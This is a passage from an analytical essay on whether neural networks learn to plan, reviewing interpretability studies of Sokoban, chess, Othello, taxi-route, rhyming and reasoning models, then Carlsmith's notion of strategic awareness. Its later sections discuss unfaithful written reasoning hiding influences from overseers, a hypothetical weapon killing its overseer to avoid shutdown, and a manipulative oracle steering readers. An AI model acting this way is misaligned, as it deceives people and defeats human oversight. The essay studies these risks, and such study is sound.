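The two teams disagreed about whether the network searches. Bush and colleagues thought its planning strongly resembled parallel bidirectional search. Taufeeque and colleagues define search more strictly, as generating several plans, evaluating their predicted outcomes and choosing the one with the highest value. They couldn't find a representation of each plan's value, or any sign that the network held two plans at once. The network's benefit from extra time was also unrelated to how many positions a standard search program had to examine. They concluded, with low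 confidence, that the network does not search.

### The algorithm in the weights

A follow-up by members of the FAR.AI team went a long way towards settling this. Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, read the plan directly from the network's grids, without probes. They examined all 96 grids and found that 59 store parts of a route. In one of these, for example, a high number at a square means that a box there will go right. They then worked out from the weights how the network builds a plan:

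1. Start. The network marks a few squares next to the boxes, the agent and the targets.
2. Extend. Some weights carry a "right" mark one square to the right, continuing a route forwards from a box. Others carry it one square to the left, continuing a route backwards from a target. Weaker weights let a route turn.
3. Stop. Walls and targets produce negative numbers, which keep routes from running through them.
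4. Prune. If a route hits an obstacle, the extension weights carry the negative numbers back along it. The last part of the route fades, and another can grow in its place.
5. Choose. If two routes lead away from the same box, each suppresses the other until only the stronger one remains.

In one test level, a box could reach its target equally well by going down then right or right then down. Both routes were visible in the network after the first tick, and the slightly stronger one eliminated the other within two steps. When the researchers removed the weights that let the routes suppress each other, both stayed active. The network can therefore hold two plans at once and choose between them, an ability the 2024 study had been unable to find.

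The network usually chooses the shorter route because that route connects sooner, not because it adds up the reward for each route. Training penalised every step, but the strength of a route does not depend on its length. If each end of a route grows by one square per tick, an eight-square route is complete after four ticks and a twelve-square route after six. By then, the shorter route may already have suppressed the longer one. The researchers used this quirk to make the agent take the longer of two paths.

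The network therefore falls somewhere between search and no search. It passes the simulation test, because its move depends on whether a predicted route ends at a target or a wall. Taufeeque and colleagues go further and call it a real example of the learned optimizer that Hubinger and colleagues warned about. This is more debatable, because Hubinger and colleagues' definition requires an explicitly represented objective. The network has numbers that make it favor routes to targets, and whether these count as an objective function depends on how strictly one reads "explicitly".

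Two further experiments support the account of the algorithm. In the first, the researchers erased the stored contents of the 59 route grids at each step, so that the network had to recompute them from the latest board, and its solve rate fell by 57.6%. Erasing the other 37 grids reduced it by 10.5%, while erasing 37 randomly chosen route grids reduced it by 41.3%. In the second, they multiplied the extension weights by 1.4, which should help long routes survive. The agent had trained only on 10×10 boards, but with this change it solved a 40×40 level.

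### Look-ahead in a chess network

Leela Chess Zero, the strongest neural chess engine, normally combines a network with tree search, as AlphaZero does. The Leela network that researchers have studied most closely learned by imitating the results of an earlier model's searches, so it isn't evidence that model-free training produces planning. Studying it can still show what a network learns from imitating search, which is also the open question about the bare Go network.

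Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, studied this network without its tree search. It is a 15-layer transformer that stores separate information for each of the 64 squares. They looked for signs that its choice of move depends on the move it would make after the opponent's reply. They call this later move the third move, counting each player's turn separately.

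The researchers started with 900,000 online puzzles and kept about 22,500 that the network solved and a weaker network did not. These puzzles were less likely to be solvable by rules of thumb alone. For each one, they made a second version with a small change, such as an extra piece, that altered the move the network chose but had little effect on the weaker network. They then ran the network on the original puzzle while replacing the activity at one square, in one layer, with the activity from the altered version. If the network then gave the right move a lower probability, that square had held information the network needed to find the move.

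In the tenth layer, replacing the activity at the square where the piece would land on the third move reduced the log odds of the correct move by 1.88 on average, enough to lower a probability of 50% to 13%. The average reduction was only 0.55 for the most important of the 61 squares not directly involved in the first move, the third move or the alteration.

Attention heads move information between positions in a transformer. One head in the twelfth layer carries this information to where the network uses it, often by linking the landing square of the third move to that of the first. Cutting this single link, one of about 1.5 million in the network, reduced the log odds by more than 1.5 in over 10% of puzzles. A simple probe predicted the landing square of the third move with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% for a probe on a copy of the network with random weights.

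This is good evidence of look-ahead, but the puzzles were not typical of chess. In 83% of them, the opponent's reply landed on the same square as the first move, usually because the network had sacrificed a piece there. The effects were weaker in the other puzzles. Jenner and colleagues also followed only one line of play, so they could not tell whether the network compares alternatives.

Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, found effects from the fifth move and weaker ones from the seventh, which seemed to be near the network's limit. In 609 puzzles with two promising lines, disrupting the squares that mattered for one line often made the network switch to the other, which suggests that it considers more than one line. But the mechanism varied greatly with the type of position. The head that Jenner and colleagues had identified was most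 important when the opponent captured on the square of the first move, and in some other types of puzzle no single head mattered much.

These results make it more plausible that the bare Go network also looks ahead, but they do not settle the question, because that network has a different design and plays a different game.

### When the network looks ahead and plays something else

A network that looks ahead may not act on what it finds. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) worked out which move the same chess network would play if its later layers contributed nothing. In many puzzles, a middle layer favoured the right move, but the final layers replaced it with a wrong one. Using filters like those of Jenner and colleagues, they found 8,648 of these "forgotten" puzzles and 23,601 that the network solved.

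They repeated the earlier tests on the forgotten puzzles and found that look-ahead was working much as usual. The landing square of the third move still mattered, cutting the link in the twelfth layer still made the right move less likely, and probes could still predict the third move with up to 79% accuracy. Yet the network played a different move, mostly a quiet one, whereas the right move was usually a check or a capture, often as part of a sacrifice. In 97% of these puzzles, the network's own estimate of who would win was more favourable after the right move than after the one it chose.

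Sandmann and colleagues suspected that the final layers were generally biased toward safe play, which is sensible in most games but wrong in these positions. When they reduced the weight the network gave to the opponent's threats, it solved 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles. On a broader set of 10,000 puzzles, the same change produced 519 new solutions and 129 new failures. They also ran the search that supplies the training targets on the forgotten puzzles, and it gave an average of 93.1% of its visits to the right move, so the targets were not at fault.

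The simulation test is therefore a matter of degree for this network. Its output in these puzzles depends on predicted consequences, since cutting the link still changes the probability of the right move. But a rule of thumb can outweigh those predictions. A developer who found a planning mechanism in a network would still need to know when something else determines its output. A network that gives a wrong answer may also have worked out the right one internally.

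### Objections to reading plans from network activity

Taufeeque and colleagues found that the Sokoban probes had relied partly on grids that were only correlated with the agent's future moves, rather than on the plan itself. But the interventions worked better when they replaced the probes with the grids they had identified. Success rose from 82.5% to 86.3% for boxes and from 20.7% to 53.2% for the agent. If the probes had only created the appearance of a plan, the interventions should have failed without them.

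Bush and colleagues chose their two concepts before looking, and Jenner and colleagues guessed that the chess network would store future moves on the squares involved. So critics could also say that the researchers found plans because they had decided in advance what a plan would look like. But such a guess can fail, as it did for the squares of the opponent's reply in chess, which had no comparable effect. The later Sokoban study also relied less on prior choices because it examined all 96 grids. The researchers could not interpret 21 of them, but these were among the 37 whose erasure did relatively little damage. The network may do something important that nobody has thought to look for, but that would add to the evidence of planning rather than cancel it.

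A more philosophical objection is that the network has a plan but no model, because an arrow on a square might represent only what the agent intends to do and not what would happen as a result. The extension weights are the best evidence against this. To continue a route, the network has to place the next mark where the box would be after the push, and stop where a wall would block the box. Taufeeque and colleagues describe this as part of a learned transition model. The model is implicit and narrow. It covers where pushes lead and what blocks them, and they do not claim that the network predicts complete future boards. Someone who thinks planning requires a separate model that could be used for other goals can reasonably deny that this network plans, but Carlsmith's definition doesn't require such a model.

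The narrow range of games is a more serious limitation. Sokoban suits this kind of planner unusually well because the whole board is visible, nothing happens by chance, and a push affects only nearby squares. The DRC's grids also match the board, which seems to matter, because a recurrent network that Guez and colleagues trained in the same way but without the grids solved only 74% of levels. The three chess studies all tested the same network for look-ahead. Bush and colleagues do report evidence of planning in a feedforward network that plays Sokoban, and in a DRC that plays Mini PacMan, a maze game with ghosts that move partly at random. But they say it is still unknown whether a generic agent can learn to plan in a generic environment.

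The Sokoban network refutes the view that model-free training cannot produce a planner, since one well-understood counterexample is enough. But a handful of small games are too little evidence to establish how often such training will produce planners elsewhere, or how far ahead they will look.

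## World models and planning in language models

Language models are a much less tidy test of planning than Sokoban. Developers first train the network to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a huge body of text, then use reinforcement learning to reward answers that people prefer or that pass a program's check. Neither stage gives the network an explicit simulator of the world, so any world model it has must be implicit.

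The training text is full of plans that people wrote, so a language model that writes a plan may only be imitating them, as in Carlsmith's business-plan example. Probing is also harder than in Sokoban, where a researcher knows the position of every box, because nobody can write down the true state of the world behind a paragraph of news. Much of the clearest evidence about world models comes from small transformers trained on artificial "languages", such as lists of moves in a board game, whose worlds researchers know completely.

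### A board inside a network that predicts moves

In Othello, two players place discs on an 8×8 board. Each move must trap at least one of the opponent's discs, and trapped discs change colour. *Emergent World Representations* (Li, Hopkins and colleagues, 2022) describes Othello-GPT, an eight-layer transformer trained on 20 million random games, each written as a list of squares. The training data included no board and no rules. On new games, the network's top prediction for the next move was illegal only 0.01% of the time, compared with 93% for an untrained copy. When the researchers removed from the training set every game that began with one particular move of the four possible openings, the error rate on games the network could not have seen was still only 0.02%, so it had not simply memorised games.

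They then trained probes to read the contents of each square from the network's activity. Linear probes got more than 20% of squares wrong, not much better than on an untrained network. Probes with one extra layer got only 1.7% wrong at the best point in the network, compared with about 26% on an untrained one, so the probes were not working out the board by themselves. When the researchers altered the activity so that the probe's output showed one disc in the other colour, the network's predictions shifted towards the moves legal on the altered board. In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023), Nanda and colleagues found that the network does represent the board linearly, and that the first linear probes did poorly because of how the researchers had set them up.

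To keep its board up to date, Othello-GPT has to compute which discs each move flips, so it has learned something about the effects of actions. But it uses this to track moves already in its input. Its training doesn't favour one legal move over another, so it has no goal to plan for, even though it has a world model.

### A street map with a confused driver

Good prediction can also go with behaviour that makes little sense as a whole. In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (2024), Vafa and colleagues trained transformers on taxi rides through Manhattan, each written as a starting point, a destination and a list of turns. The most accurate network, which had trained on random walks, made legal turns 99% of the time. But even a random guess is sometimes legal, so the researchers devised stricter tests:

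- **Reconstruction.** They generated many rides and drew the map that the rides implied, using real streets wherever they could. The result included streets with physically impossible orientations. When they took rides from the true map and added errors at the same rate, the implied map was much closer to the truth.
- **Detours.** Three quarters of the time, they forced the taxi to take the legal turn that the network rated least likely. The network's later turns became much worse.
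- **Compression.** They took two routes of equal length to the same intersection, with the same destination. Any good continuation of one is a good continuation of the other, but the network often treated them differently.

Vafa and colleagues concluded that the network had come nowhere near recovering the street map.

In *World Modeling in Transformers*, Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026) found an accurate map in the internal activity of the random-walk network. They could identify 99.6% of the 4,516 intersections from this activity, each with at least 90% accuracy. When they changed the taxi's encoded position to an intersection next to its destination, the network made the turn that completed the trip from there.

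Their test of the streets is the most relevant to planning. They inserted the representation of an intersection, gave the network a move, and checked which intersection's representation grew most. The correct next intersection ranked first for 76.6% of the streets they tested and in the top five for 93.3%. The network therefore has a model of where turns lead, as well as a representation of the taxi's present position.

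The network's failures come mostly from losing track of its position. The representations of thousands of intersections share a small part of the network's activity, so they overlap. Training rides typically began 9 moves from their destination, compared with 32 in the reconstruction test. When the network is deep into a ride and still far from its goal, the signal for its true position weakens, and the signal for an overlapping intersection can replace it. The network may then choose a turn that is legal at that intersection but not at its true position. This sort of error led to illegal moves in 8.5% of the test rides. Strengthening the correct signal or removing the interference made illegal moves much less likely.

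The compression test turned out to measure much the same weakness. Beckmann and colleagues examined 146 pairs of routes, each pair ending at the same intersection. The network correctly identified that intersection for every pair, including the 94 that failed the test. Moving the destination further away lowered the scores from 0.983 to 0.167, even though the network still almost always identified where the two routes met.

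The two sets of findings are compatible. Vafa and colleagues tested whether the network's outputs over long rides were consistent with a single map, while Beckmann and colleagues tested whether the network contained an accurate map and used it. Someone with a perfect map who keeps misjudging where she is will give directions that seem to come from a bad map. A passenger would care more about the first result, but the second is more informative about what a network has learned. It shows that a system can have a good world model even if it is too unreliable for the theorem about general agents to apply.

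The network also has what Beckmann and colleagues call a goal compass, a representation of the direction from the taxi to its destination. When they set the compass to north or south, the taxi went that way. When they removed it, the turns stayed legal but the taxi had great difficulty reaching distant destinations. Heading roughly towards the goal is a rule of thumb, and they do not report that the network compares possible routes. The network appears to be a clear case of a system that can predict the effects of actions but mostly navigates without comparing them.

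### Orbits without gravity

A year later, Vafa and colleagues tested whether a network's knowledge carries over to a new task. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025), they introduced the "inductive bias probe". The researcher gives a trained network a small amount of data about a new quantity and sees how it extrapolates. They trained a transformer to predict the motion of planets and then tested it on gravitational force. Under Newton's law, the force between two bodies depends only on their masses m₁ and m₂ and the distance r between them:

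F = G m₁m₂ / r²

A network that had learned this mechanism should need only a few examples to get the remaining forces right. The transformer predicted the orbits accurately, but its predictions of force followed no sensible law. The researchers used a program that searches for a formula to fit the data, and it found a nonsensical one. *From Kepler to Newton* (2026), which investigates the cause of this failure, reports that it persisted with as many as 20 billion tokens of training data.

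That paper's title refers to two ways of predicting an orbit. Kepler fitted an ellipse to the path of a planet, and Newton explained the path by a force. An ellipse is enough to predict where a planet will be next year, so training on orbits did little to make the network learn about forces. Like MuZero's model, the network is reliable for the quantities it was trained to predict and may be wrong about others. An ellipse would not be enough for a planner that had to predict the effect of firing a rocket, because a spacecraft under power leaves its ellipse.

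The street-map and orbit tests therefore measure different things. The taxi network had learned the structure of its environment but could not always apply it on unusually long rides. The orbit network predicted well in its own task, but what it had learned did not carry over to a closely related one. Vafa and colleagues also found that models that scored better on the inductive bias probe did better when trained further on new tasks that depended on the same world model.

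### Planning a line of verse

Rhyming verse is a rare case of ordinary text with a known goal several words ahead. In 2025, Jack Lindsey and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic studied how their model Claude 3.5 Haiku completed a couplet whose first line was "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". The model's second line compared the man's hunger to "a starving rabbit".

At the line break, before the model had written any of the next line, its activity already contained components for the words "rabbit" and "habit". When the researchers suppressed the components for "rabbit", the line tended to end in "habit" instead, and the words before it changed to fit. When they inserted components for an unrelated word, such as "green", in a random sample of 25 poems, the model ended the line with that word 70% of the time. The intervention worked only at the line break. The researchers found components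 for planned words in about half the poems they examined. In the rest, their tool may have missed them, or the model may not always plan.

This is close to Carlsmith's example of a model that plans a line of poetry. It passes the simulation test in a narrow sense, since the only consequence the model predicts is the end of its own sentence. It is therefore weak evidence that the model would predict the effects of its words on a reader.

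Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026), in *What's the plan?*, objected that the evidence consisted of a few persuasive examples from a closed model outsiders could not examine. They tested 23 open models with 1 billion to 32 billion parameters (roughly, weights). For each pair of rhymes, they calculated the average difference in the model's activity between first lines ending in one sound and first lines ending in the other. They then added this difference to the model's activity at the end of a new first line. In most models, the new rhyme appeared about as often as the model normally rhymed.

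They also checked whether the words in the middle of the second line prepared for the new rhyme. They deleted the first line and the last word of the second, then asked the model to fill in the missing word. For example, when they steered one model towards the sound of "light", it followed a line ending in "wing" with a line about something "bathed in a golden light". "Light" is easy to guess after "golden", even without knowing the line is from a poem. When completing lines written without steering, every model supplied words with the original rhyme more often than chance, and steering produced similar rates for the new rhymes.

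Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, use a stricter definition of planning. The model must represent a future word, and that representation must cause it both to produce the word and to choose earlier words that lead up to it. A model that completes "The capital of Texas" with "is Austin" may represent "Austin" early, but it would have written "is" anyway. The choice between "a" and "an" is a better test. After "Someone who handles financial records is", the correct article depends on whether the next word will be "accountant".

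Of the five Qwen-3 model sizes whose mechanisms the researchers examined, only the 14-billion-parameter version reliably chose "an" when it was needed. The smallest versions always chose "a". Suppressing the components for the planned word made "an" less likely, and strengthening them fixed many of the middle-sized models' errors. The results were weaker for couplets. The researchers could change the rhyme in the larger models, but the resulting second line led up to the new rhyme no better than the original line had. They concluded that even the larger models seldom planned far ahead.

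The disagreement with Maar and colleagues may come partly from differences between the tests. Maar and colleagues removed the first line, so only the wording of the second could suggest a rhyme. Hanna and Ameisen left the first line in place and kept steering the model towards the new rhyme, which could have hidden any help from the second line's wording. They also identified the rhyming components with a rule of thumb that they say misses a fair number. So small models probably prepare for a rhyme to some extent, though much less than the rabbit example suggests.

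*Where's the Plan?* (Ma and Rui, 2026) examined where models from three open families store a coming rhyme. In the larger models, probes could read the rhyme from the activity at the line break. Replacing that activity with activity from a poem with a different rhyme often changed the rhyme in Gemma-3-27B, with a success rate of up to 63%, though that figure comes from only five pairs of poems. The replacement had almost no effect in the other models, including a Llama model with 70 billion parameters. Those models relied on the last word of the first line throughout.

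Their result is a good example of a probe finding information that the network doesn't use. It also weakens part of the case made by Maar and colleagues, who mostly steered at the last word of the first line. Changing the activity there may only make the model treat the line as if it ended in another sound, and a model that chose each word without planning ahead would then produce a different rhyme too. This objection applies less to Maar and colleagues' test of the words in the middle of the second line.

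Rhyming may also be unusual. In ordinary text, Ma and Rui's probes predicted the eighth token ahead no better than a guess based on how common each token was. Hanna and Ameisen suggest that text prediction puts little pressure on a model to plan, because the training text always supplies the correct earlier words. If the model wrongly predicts "a", the text still gives it "an" before it has to predict "accountant". Reinforcement learning may favour planning more strongly, because the model learns from its own outputs and has to continue from its own mistakes.

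### Reasoning in writing

A language model has only a fixed number of layers in which to choose each token, like the bare Go network choosing a move. Reasoning models get around this limit by writing at length before they answer. Each token they write becomes part of the input for the next, so later computation can build on earlier results. A network with 50 layers that writes 2,000 tokens has up to 100,000 layers of computation in sequence, compared with 50 for a single token. However, results from the last layer can return to the first only through a written token, so intermediate results that need further work from the start of the network have to pass through the text.

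A model that reasons in writing can do what tree search does in AlphaGo. It can name a move, describe the likely reply, then reject the move and try another. In *Extracting Search Trees from LLM Reasoning Traces Reveals Myopic Planning*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) studied this by running a tournament between 27 language models in a game where players try to place four pieces in a row on a 4×9 board. For the 14 models whose full reasoning they could see, they used another language model to turn 9,696 passages of reasoning into search trees. Models that considered more possibilities tended to win more games.

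They also entered one model, GPT-OSS-120B, at two levels of reasoning effort. With the same weights, the model wrote longer reasoning and won more often at the higher setting, so it passes the thinking-time test. Garfinkel's objection to calling the bare Go network a planner does not apply here, and the reasoning-effort setting is the kind of adjustable control he and Carlsmith agreed would be worrying.

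### Whether the written plan determines the choice

A model could write out a search and then choose its move on other grounds. To test this, Chen and colleagues deleted parts of three models' reasoning, had each model choose again using the reasoning that was left, and counted how often the move changed.

| Reasoning removed | Moves changed in each of the three models |
|---|---|
| Final statement of the decision | 0.0% to 2.1% |
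| Final statement and everything about the chosen move | 32.0%, 38.8%, 60.2% |
| Final statement and everything about the most discussed alternative | 1.2%, 0.0%, 0.4% |
| Final statement and the deeper look-ahead about the chosen move | 4.1%, 2.5%, 4.5% |

The written reasoning affects the choice of move, but almost entirely through the paragraphs that introduce a move and describe its immediate consequences. The text about what might happen several moves later makes almost no difference.

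A second analysis supported the same conclusion. The researchers tried to predict each model's moves with two formulas. The first scored the board immediately after each candidate move. The second scored the positions at the ends of the search tree and worked backwards, assuming that each player would choose the best option. The first formula made better predictions for every model. When the two predicted different moves, the first was right 1,236 times and the second 512 times. Earlier research on people playing the same game had found the opposite. People also looked four to six moves ahead, whereas the models' searches reached average depths of one to about three and a half.

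The deletion experiment probably understates the value of looking ahead, because a model may write a short verdict on a move after a long analysis, and the verdict can remain when the researchers delete the analysis. The comparison of formulas does not have this problem, so the main conclusion still looks sound for this game. Chen and colleagues note that looking only a short way ahead may even be sensible if a model's predictions of later positions are unreliable. By the simulation test, these models plan, but mostly one move deep, and they write down a good deal of look-ahead that they hardly use.

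Other evidence shows that stated reasoning can misrepresent how a model got its answer. Miles Turpin and colleagues found in 2023 that when they biased models towards a wrong answer, the models often wrote explanations that rationalised it. Maar and colleagues say this also applies to newer reasoning models, and that rationalising is itself a kind of planning because the model must have represented its conclusion before writing the argument for it. Lindsey's team found a simpler mismatch in Claude 3.5 Haiku. When asked how it had added 36 and 59, the model described carrying the one, but its internal activity showed one process estimating the sum and another working out the last digit.

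This bears on Garfinkel's fear that a planner could try out and discard bad schemes where no human could see them. A model's written reasoning shows some of the discarded plans, but overseers cannot assume it includes everything that influenced the decision. Hanna and Ameisen found little complex planning in the internal activity of models with up to 14 billion parameters, but the ability grew with size, and the most capable models are far larger.

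### Scores on planning benchmarks

Planning researchers usually test systems on puzzles written in a formal language called PDDL, such as Blocksworld, where the task is to rearrange stacks of blocks by moving one block at a time. The PDDL description lists the objects, the starting state, the goal and the available actions, including what each action requires and what it changes. A program can use this description to check every step of a proposed plan. PlanBench, a widely used collection of such tasks for language models, includes versions with disguised names, so that a model cannot rely on knowing what "stack" means.

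Current models have come close to the maximum score on PlanBench. *End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents* (2025) reports that Gemini-3-flash, working alone, solved an average of 97% of the tasks in four of its datasets. GPT-5-mini averaged 76.6%, with large differences between datasets.

The Blocksworld problems in PlanBench are small, with at most five blocks and solutions of at most 16 steps. Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025), in *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, generated 360 new and much harder tasks from eight domains in an international planning competition. Some had as many as 477 blocks and plans of more than 1,000 steps. They compared language models working without outside tools to conventional planning programs, which had 30 minutes per task. They have since added results for Gemini 3.1 Pro, a 2026 model.

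| System | Tasks solved, normal names | Tasks solved, random names |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 233 | 203 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |
| Scorpion Maidu, the best planning program | 234 | 234 |

Some of the models' correct plans ran to several hundred steps, and one by GPT-5 had 1,729. To write a plan that long without an illegal step, a model must somehow keep track of the consequences of earlier steps. But the prompt gives it the rules that determine those consequences, whereas the Othello and street-map networks had to learn their worlds from examples. The benchmarks therefore test whether a model can use a world model it is given, and are much weaker evidence of whether it has an accurate one of its own.

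### Retrieving plans and working them out

The computer scientist Subbarao Kambhampati is the best-known critic of the claim that language models can plan. *A Dialectic Pipeline for Improving LLM Robustness* (2026) summarises his view that they are "universal approximate retrievers", with a giant but not entirely reliable memory that works like a person's fast, intuitive thinking and nothing like slow deliberation. On this view, a model that appears to plan is adapting plans it has seen. Kambhampati's 2024 position paper argued that language models cannot plan by themselves but can help other systems do so.

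He argues that a system that takes the same amount of time to produce every token cannot be reasoning in a principled way, since harder problems need more work. This is still a good argument about a single forward pass, but it is much weaker against reasoning models, which can write more tokens when a problem is harder. Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote far more on the tasks with random names, sometimes reaching its limit of 65,536 tokens. Corrêa and colleagues think that training for reasoning probably explains much of the jump from GPT-4.1 to GPT-5.

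Kambhampati's broader prediction that language models would be unable to plan unaided was wrong, at least if planning means finding valid plans for new problems. His claim that they depend on familiar material is better supported, but the dependence is shrinking. When random names replaced the familiar ones in the tasks, DeepSeek-R1 solved 41% fewer, GPT-5 26% fewer and Gemini 3.1 Pro 6% fewer.

Gemini's reasoning showed that it often recognised four of the eight domains despite the random names, but never the other four. It solved seven fewer tasks in each group. If it had been relying on memories of those puzzles, its score should have fallen more in the domains it never recognised.

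He was also right that language models need outside checking. They don't guarantee that a plan is valid or that they will find one if it exists, and Corrêa and colleagues had to run every plan through a separate checking program. Combining models with formal tools still helps in some cases. *End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents* describes a system built around PDDL that raised GPT-5-mini's average on PlanBench from 76.6% to 91.6%. GPT-5.4 also improved greatly with the system, but Gemini-3-flash gained almost nothing. Conventional planners can solve many of the harder tasks in seconds on a single processor core, using a tiny fraction of the energy that language models use.

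The remaining dispute is largely about what counts as retrieval. In Blocksworld, Gemini often put every block on the table and then built the required stacks. It could easily have learned this well-known method from its training text. It still has to work out which block to move next in a problem nobody has posed before, so it is not retrieving the plan itself. But because the method works without comparing alternatives, success in Blocksworld is poor evidence of look-ahead.

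Sokoban is more demanding in this respect because its pushes can be irreversible. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 15 of the 45 Sokoban tasks, compared with 22 for Scorpion Maidu, and did best in domains with repetitive patterns of action. That fits Kambhampati's view fairly well. However, Gemini also solved more Floortile tasks than Scorpion Maidu, 25 to 21, and in that domain robots can trap themselves because they cannot cross floor they have painted.

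## Strategic awareness and how it differs from planning

To solve a Floortile puzzle, a language model has to predict where the robots and the wet paint will be, but it doesn't have to predict anything about the people who set the puzzle or what they might do to the model afterwards. Carlsmith says a planner has "strategic awareness" if its world model also covers such people and what they might do to it.

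On his definition, a planner has strategic awareness if the models it plans with are broad and accurate enough to show roughly what would follow from gaining or keeping various kinds of power over people and the real world. By power he means whatever helps many different agents pursue many different objectives, such as money and computing power. As a rough guide, he suggests that a strategically aware system could say, about as well as people can, what would happen if it had more computing power or if it tried to stop people from switching it off. He accepts that awareness comes in degrees, and he applies the same "close enough" standard to it as he does to planning.

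A system that could answer both questions would still not count as strategically aware if it never used the answers. Carlsmith says that systems like GPT-3, for example, would have to use whatever they know about power to generate plans.

### Knowing about power and planning with that knowledge

Planning and knowledge of power can occur separately.

| | Knows what power would bring about | Does not know |
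|---|---|---|
| **Plans** | A person deciding whether to run for office | AlphaGo |
| **Does not plan** | Possibly a text predictor | A thermostat |

Planning requires a model of the domain in which the system plans, but nothing broader. AlphaGo plans very well with a model that covers only the Go board. More search would not broaden that model, because every simulation ends in another Go position, whether the program runs 1,600 or 16 million of them. No simulation can include an event outside the game, such as an engineer unplugging the machine. Carlsmith also doubted that the self-driving cars of 2021 were strategically aware. He had not investigated the matter, but he understood them to combine route planning on a fairly crude map with short-term predictions of behaviour on the road.

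A text predictor may have strategic awareness without planning. To predict news reports, memoirs and company histories, it may have to learn a lot about how people gain and lose power. But if it is only imitating what people write, it does not use this knowledge to plan.

Some systems may be able to plan and have knowledge of power without using that knowledge when they plan. Claude 3.5 Haiku planned to end a line of verse with "rabbit", and it had probably also learned a fair amount about computers and off switches from its training data. We have no reason to think this knowledge affected the rhyme. Being in the top left cell of the table is therefore necessary but not sufficient for strategic awareness, because the system must also use its knowledge of power when it plans.

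In a February 2025 essay, the second in his series *How do we solve the alignment problem?*, Carlsmith adds two distinctions. A language model might be capable of some planning even when planning doesn't determine a particular output. And a planner that understands how power would help it might never consider a plan to obtain any. Its search could leave out plans it would have preferred as well as plans it would have rejected.

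### How much the model has to cover

Two reviewers of Carlsmith's 2021 report found the idea of strategic awareness unclear. The philosopher David Thorstad wanted to know how broad the awareness had to be, and the forecaster Eli Lifland wanted a clearer account of what it is.

A program that assigns jobs to processors in a data centre might predict the effect of having more processors better than any person could, and so do very well on the first of Carlsmith's sample questions, which is about computing power. If its model contains no people, it can't answer the second, which involves them. Even if awareness comes in degrees, it is unclear whether this program has half of it or none. The comparison with human ability is also imprecise, since a general and a shop assistant would give very different accounts of what follows from seizing power.

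Strategic awareness doesn't require much, whatever the exact standard is. In his answers to Open Philanthropy, Garfinkel said that a couch potato who spends most of the time at home playing video games would surely count as strategically aware, and Carlsmith agreed.

For safety, the breadth of a system's model probably matters less than whether it covers a particular route to power. Garfinkel's summary of the report mentions an autonomous weapon that can predict that killing its overseer would prevent the overseer from shutting it down. Such a weapon could be dangerous to its overseer even if it knew nothing about elections or financial markets. A system with an excellent model of elections would have no reason to plan around its overseer if it had no idea that anyone could switch it off. Asking which kinds of power a system's model covers is therefore more informative than asking whether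 the system is strategically aware. Whether a planner with such a model would seek power is a separate question. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, argues that none of the leading defences of instrumental convergence establishes a version strong enough to support the claim that it would.

### Merging awareness with capability

Carlsmith's argument concerns systems with three properties: planning, strategic awareness and "advanced capabilities". A system has advanced capabilities if it outperforms the best humans at tasks that bring significant power in today's world, such as scientific research, hacking or political strategy. Garfinkel found this list inelegant. In his answers to Open Philanthropy, he suggested replacing it with the single condition that the system can accurately predict that certain actions would probably give it very significant and lasting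 power over its users.

This condition is neater, and it deals with part of the complaint about scope. The data-centre program fails it because extra processors would give the program no power over anyone, and its model contains no users anyway. The condition also brings in capability, since a system can't accurately predict that it would succeed at something it is too weak to do. A household robot might understand exactly why control of the fuse box would be useful but have no means of keeping the family away from it. Garfinkel and Carlsmith both liked how Garfinkel's version described the problem for developers, who may have to build systems that can work out how to seize power but choose not to.

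Carlsmith defines "advanced" capabilities relative to today's world, to leave room for a future in which everybody's defences have improved. Suppose a system could easily defeat the computer security of 2021, but by the time anyone builds it, other AI systems guard every bank and power station. The system still has advanced capabilities by Carlsmith's definition, but it might not by Garfinkel's, because its attacks would gain it nothing lasting and it could accurately predict that.

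Carlsmith's other reservation was that Garfinkel's definition would include an "oracle" that answers questions but doesn't use its ability to plan in pursuit of any objective, even though it might produce a sound plan for taking control of a company. Carlsmith wanted to leave this oracle out. That is consistent with his report, which says that systems that can only answer questions may count as agents, because such systems can choose their answers in different ways. Suppose two oracles are asked about a company's weaknesses. The first gives the answer that best matches the evidence. The second predicts what its reader will do after reading each possible answer, and gives the one that leads to the result it favours. Only the second is planning in Carlsmith's sense, even if their answers are identical. The first could still be dangerous, because a person could carry out the plan in its answer.

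A system might have advanced capabilities, and perhaps planning, without strategic awareness. A developer would want to know that, which is another reason to keep awareness and capability apart. *Investigating the role of agency in AI x-risk* assumes that a system which outperforms the best humans at military, business and political strategy could model power accurately. That seems a reasonable assumption for those fields, because modelling power is most of what strategy involves. It is less reasonable for others on Carlsmith's list. For example, a system might design new materials better than any chemist while modelling only molecules.

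### Why awareness may be hard to withhold

Even if planners don't need strategic awareness, there are several reasons to expect that developers would find it difficult to build capable ones without it.

Language models may gain strategic awareness from the way developers now train them. Carlsmith observed in 2021 that training on huge amounts of internet text seems a poor way to limit what a system understands about its strategic situation. The text includes accounts of coups and company takeovers, and much discussion of AI systems that people try to switch off. Developers may also find that the cheapest way to automate many different tasks is to train one general system with a broad picture of how the world works, then adapt it to each task with a little extra data. The system would then have that broad picture even when a task didn't require it.

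Removing the sensitive material might not be enough, since a capable system can infer one fact from others. Carlsmith makes this point in general terms. As an illustration, suppose a developer deletes every document that mentions switching off an AI system. The remaining documents still include the facts that computers stop when they lose power and that the system runs on a computer. From these two facts, the system could infer that cutting the power would switch it off. To prevent this, the developer would have to remove one of the two facts, and do the same for every other pair that supports the same conclusion.

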